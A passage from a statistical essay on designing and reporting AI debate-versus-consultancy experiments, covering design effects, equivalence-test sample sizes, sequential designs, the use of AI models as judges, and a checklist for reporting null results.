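For the GPT-4 comparison, these design effects raise the standard error from 6.4 points to about 8. The 90% interval, which ran from −12.6 to +8.4, now runs from about −15 to +11. It no longer excludes a gain of 10 points (p ≈ 0.07), so the null result with GPT-4 does not rule out a gain as large as the one found with human debaters.

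The same correction raises the standard error for the human experts from 5.3 points to about 6, which widens the interval to about −1 to +22. The p-value is then just above 0.05, but this correction is rougher than the paper's own model, which uses each judge's individual results and puts the p-value just below 0.05.

The variance estimate for GPT-4 consultancy is very uncertain. It comes from 76 judgments, and Michael and colleagues give no interval for it. If the true variance were as small as the one for human consultancy, the correction would matter much less.

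Their model includes no effects for stories or questions. They checked separately whether judgments on the same question agreed more than judgments in general. In human debates, the variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, so they saw no clear sign that the choice of question decided the outcome.

But this check has little power. The 155 debates covered about 107 questions, so at most about 48 questions came up more than once. If 48 questions had two debates each, the interval for the variance within questions would run from about 0.09 to 0.21. At the lower end, differences between questions would account for roughly a third of the total variance. We can't estimate the variance within questions for GPT-4 consultancy because no question came up twice.

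### Sample sizes for an equivalence test

Lakens gives a formula for the sample an equivalence test needs if the true difference is zero. For a difference between two accuracies, it becomes

n = 2p(1 − p)(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

where n is the number of independent judgments in each arm and Δ is the margin. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 1.282. If accuracy is 80% and the margin is 10 points, n is about 275. Halving the margin quadruples the sample.

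The table also shows the sample size with a design effect of 2, and the total person-hours that sample would need if every session took the two person-hours estimated for a human debate. The last two columns give the smallest numbers of judges and questions that could be enough. They assume the true gain has a standard deviation of 10 points between judges and 20 points between questions, and each minimum ignores every other source of error.

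| Margin | Independent judgments per arm | With a design effect of 2 | Person-hours, both arms | Fewest judges | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 275 | 550 | 2,200 | 9 | 35 |
| 5 points | 1,100 | 2,200 | 8,800 | 35 | 138 |
| 2 points | 6,850 | 13,700 | 54,800 | 215 | 857 |

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions in about seven months, divided among four groups. If the design effect is 2, a single comparison would need about 1,100 sessions to establish equivalence within 10 points. No single team using human debaters could collect enough sessions to establish it within 2 points.

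A study with barely more than the minimum number of judges or questions needs far more judgments. For example, if the margin is 5 points and the gain varies by 10 points between judges and 15 between questions, a study with 400 questions and 50 judges needs about 9,000 judgments in each arm. It needs about 2,400 with 100 judges and about 1,700 with 200. Doubling the judges from 50 to 100 therefore cuts the number of judgments by nearly three quarters, but doubling them again cuts it by much less.

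All these figures assume the protocols are exactly equal. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* warns against assuming this just because it makes the required sample smaller. If debate truly added 2 points, ruling out a gain of 5 would take about 2,200 independent judgments in each arm instead of 1,100. If it truly added 5 points, no sample would be large enough, because the claim that the gain is below 5 would be false.

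The required sample size also depends on the judges' accuracy, because right-or-wrong answers vary most when accuracy is near 50%. If judges are right 60% of the time, a study needs a sample 1.5 times as large as the table shows.

Researchers who plan a study this way need to know how much the gain varies, and debate papers rarely report it. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* explains how to use a free online calculator in which users enter the share of the total variance that comes from each source. In its worked example, differences in the effect between participants account for less than 0.1% of the variance.

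Even a small share of the total variation can matter a great deal. If debate's gain varies by 10 points between judges and accuracy is 80%, that variation is only about 1.6% of the total on the scale Judd and colleagues use, but it is enough to keep a study with 30 judges from reaching 80% power for a 5-point margin. A pilot with five judges can't estimate a share that small, so researchers would do better to plan for several plausible values.

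### Cheaper ways to get the same precision

The simplest way to reduce the number of judgments needed is to use the same questions under both protocols. One person can't judge a question twice, because the first session reveals too much. But half the judges can see a question as a debate and the other half as a consultancy, then swap for the next question. If differences in question difficulty account for a quarter of the variance, the study needs about a quarter fewer judgments. The gain from debate still varies between questions, so the study still needs many of them.

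Researchers can also record each debate once and show it to several judges. Suppose each debate takes an hour and a half of debaters' time and half an hour of each judge's time, and judgments of the same debate have a correlation of 0.2. With one judge per debate, each independent judgment takes two hours. With four judges, the equivalent of one independent judgment takes 1.4 hours, but with twenty it takes almost 2.8, because later judgments of the same debate add little new information. When AI systems write the debates at almost no cost, it is better to give each judge a new debate.

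Judges of a recorded debate can't ask questions. When Michael and colleagues piloted debates without any contact between judges and debaters for their 2023 study, judges were left with basic confusions, and debaters often stopped too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing they had been. A precise null result from recordings would therefore apply only to recorded debate, and an interactive version might still help.

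Asking judges for probabilities can add information that is lost when their answers are only marked right or wrong. Suppose that after consultancy, judges are 95% sure of their answer half the time and 65% sure the other half, and that debate raises the share of 95% answers to two thirds. If their confidence is accurate, they are right 80% of the time after consultancy and 85% after debate. Detecting this difference would take about 25% fewer judgments with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, than with accuracy.

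Real judges are less well calibrated. In a 2023 study of human debates, judges who claimed at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. With the logarithmic score used in that study, a judge who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores −6.6, so a few such mistakes can cancel much of the added precision. The Brier score has no such extremes, but it needs its own margin, and few people could say how much it would have to improve to justify a new protocol.

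A *sequential design* lets researchers stop a study as soon as the answer is clear. They have to plan the checks and use a stricter threshold at each, because checking five times at the usual threshold raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

For example, a team might plan 600 independent judgments per arm and test halfway and at the end for equivalence within 10 points, using a significance threshold of about 0.03 each time. If accuracy is 80% and the protocols are equal, the team has about a 76% chance of being able to stop halfway. The average sample is about 370 judgments per arm, compared with about 530 for a fixed design that is equally likely to show equivalence. However, a study that stops early for equivalence tends to underestimate any small difference, because it stops when the observed difference happens to be near zero.

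Lakens says that usually only a meta-analysis will have enough power for narrow margins. Eight laboratories with 27 judges each would have 216 judges, just above the minimum of 215 for a 2-point margin. The laboratories would also need to use different questions from one another. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should draw a new sample of materials, often a larger one, just as it draws new participants. If all eight laboratories used the same stories, the pooled result would be very precise for those stories but might not hold for others.

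Preregistering the margin can also reduce the number of judgments a study needs. With a 10-point margin, a team that commits in advance to testing only for a worthwhile gain needs about 200 independent judgments per arm instead of 275, but it can't then claim that debate does no harm.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges would make these sample sizes affordable. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from models and 507 from people. But many decisions by one model, like many by one person, give a precise estimate of how that judge decides and little information about other judges.

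Their results for five commercial models, tested without instructions about what to believe, show the difference. Each model judged close to 200 debates.

| Model as judge | Right before | Right after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 |

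The average change is almost exactly zero. If the five models were a random sample of AI judges, the interval for that average would run from about −6 to +6 points, even with nearly a thousand judgments. A team that tested only GPT-5.2 would have reported a significant gain, and one that tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have reported a loss.

Running the same model again adds little information. Carro and colleagues set the commercial models to give their most probable answer each time, so a second run on the same debate would mostly repeat the first. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. When the researchers enlarged panels of Claude Sonnet 4 from three judges to seven, final accuracy did not improve significantly.

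The commercial models in the table also had much less room to improve than people did, because they were right about 85% to 93% of the time before reading anything, while people in the same study were right about half the time. Michael and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 had probably seen the public-domain stories they used in its training data. If an AI judge can recall the story, there is no expertise gap for the debate to close.

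The October 2026 study also found that debate helped people but not most of the models, so a null result with AI judges can't show that debate has no effect on people. A gain with AI judges wouldn't show that debate helps people either.

AI judges can still reduce the number of human judgments a study needs. They can screen out ambiguous questions, or show that a debater argues too badly to be worth testing on people. Researchers can also have a model judge thousands of debates, have people judge a random subset, and use the model's verdicts to correct for chance differences between the subset and the full set. The estimate still describes human judges. If the model's verdicts correlate with the human ones at ρ, the variance that comes from individual judgments falls by a share of up to ρ². A correlation of 0.5 would therefore save at most a quarter of the human judgments, and a correlation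 of 0.3 at most 9%.

### What a report of a null should contain

Readers can interpret a null result for themselves if the paper gives them the following:

- the accuracy gain in percentage points, with a 90% and a 95% interval that allow for repeated judges and questions
- the margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the data
- the numbers of judges, questions, source texts and sessions, and how many sessions each judge completed
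- how much the gain varied between judges and between questions
- accuracy in the comparison condition, and the highest accuracy that flawed questions would allow
- evidence that the protocol had a chance to work, such as how often a lone consultant fooled the judge
- the individual judgments, labelled by judge and question, so that others can apply a different margin or combine studies

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends giving the margin in raw units, because a margin in standard deviations depends on how much the sample happened to vary.

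A short report of this kind on the 2023 GPT-4 comparison might read as follows. Judges were right in 68 of 87 debates and 61 of 76 consultancies, a difference of −2.1 percentage points. Allowing for differences between judges, the 90% interval runs from about −15 to +11 points, and the researchers set no margin in advance. The result is inconclusive for gains of 10 points or less. GPT-4 fooled judges in only 13% of the consultancies in which it defended a wrong answer, so there were few deceptions for debate to expose.
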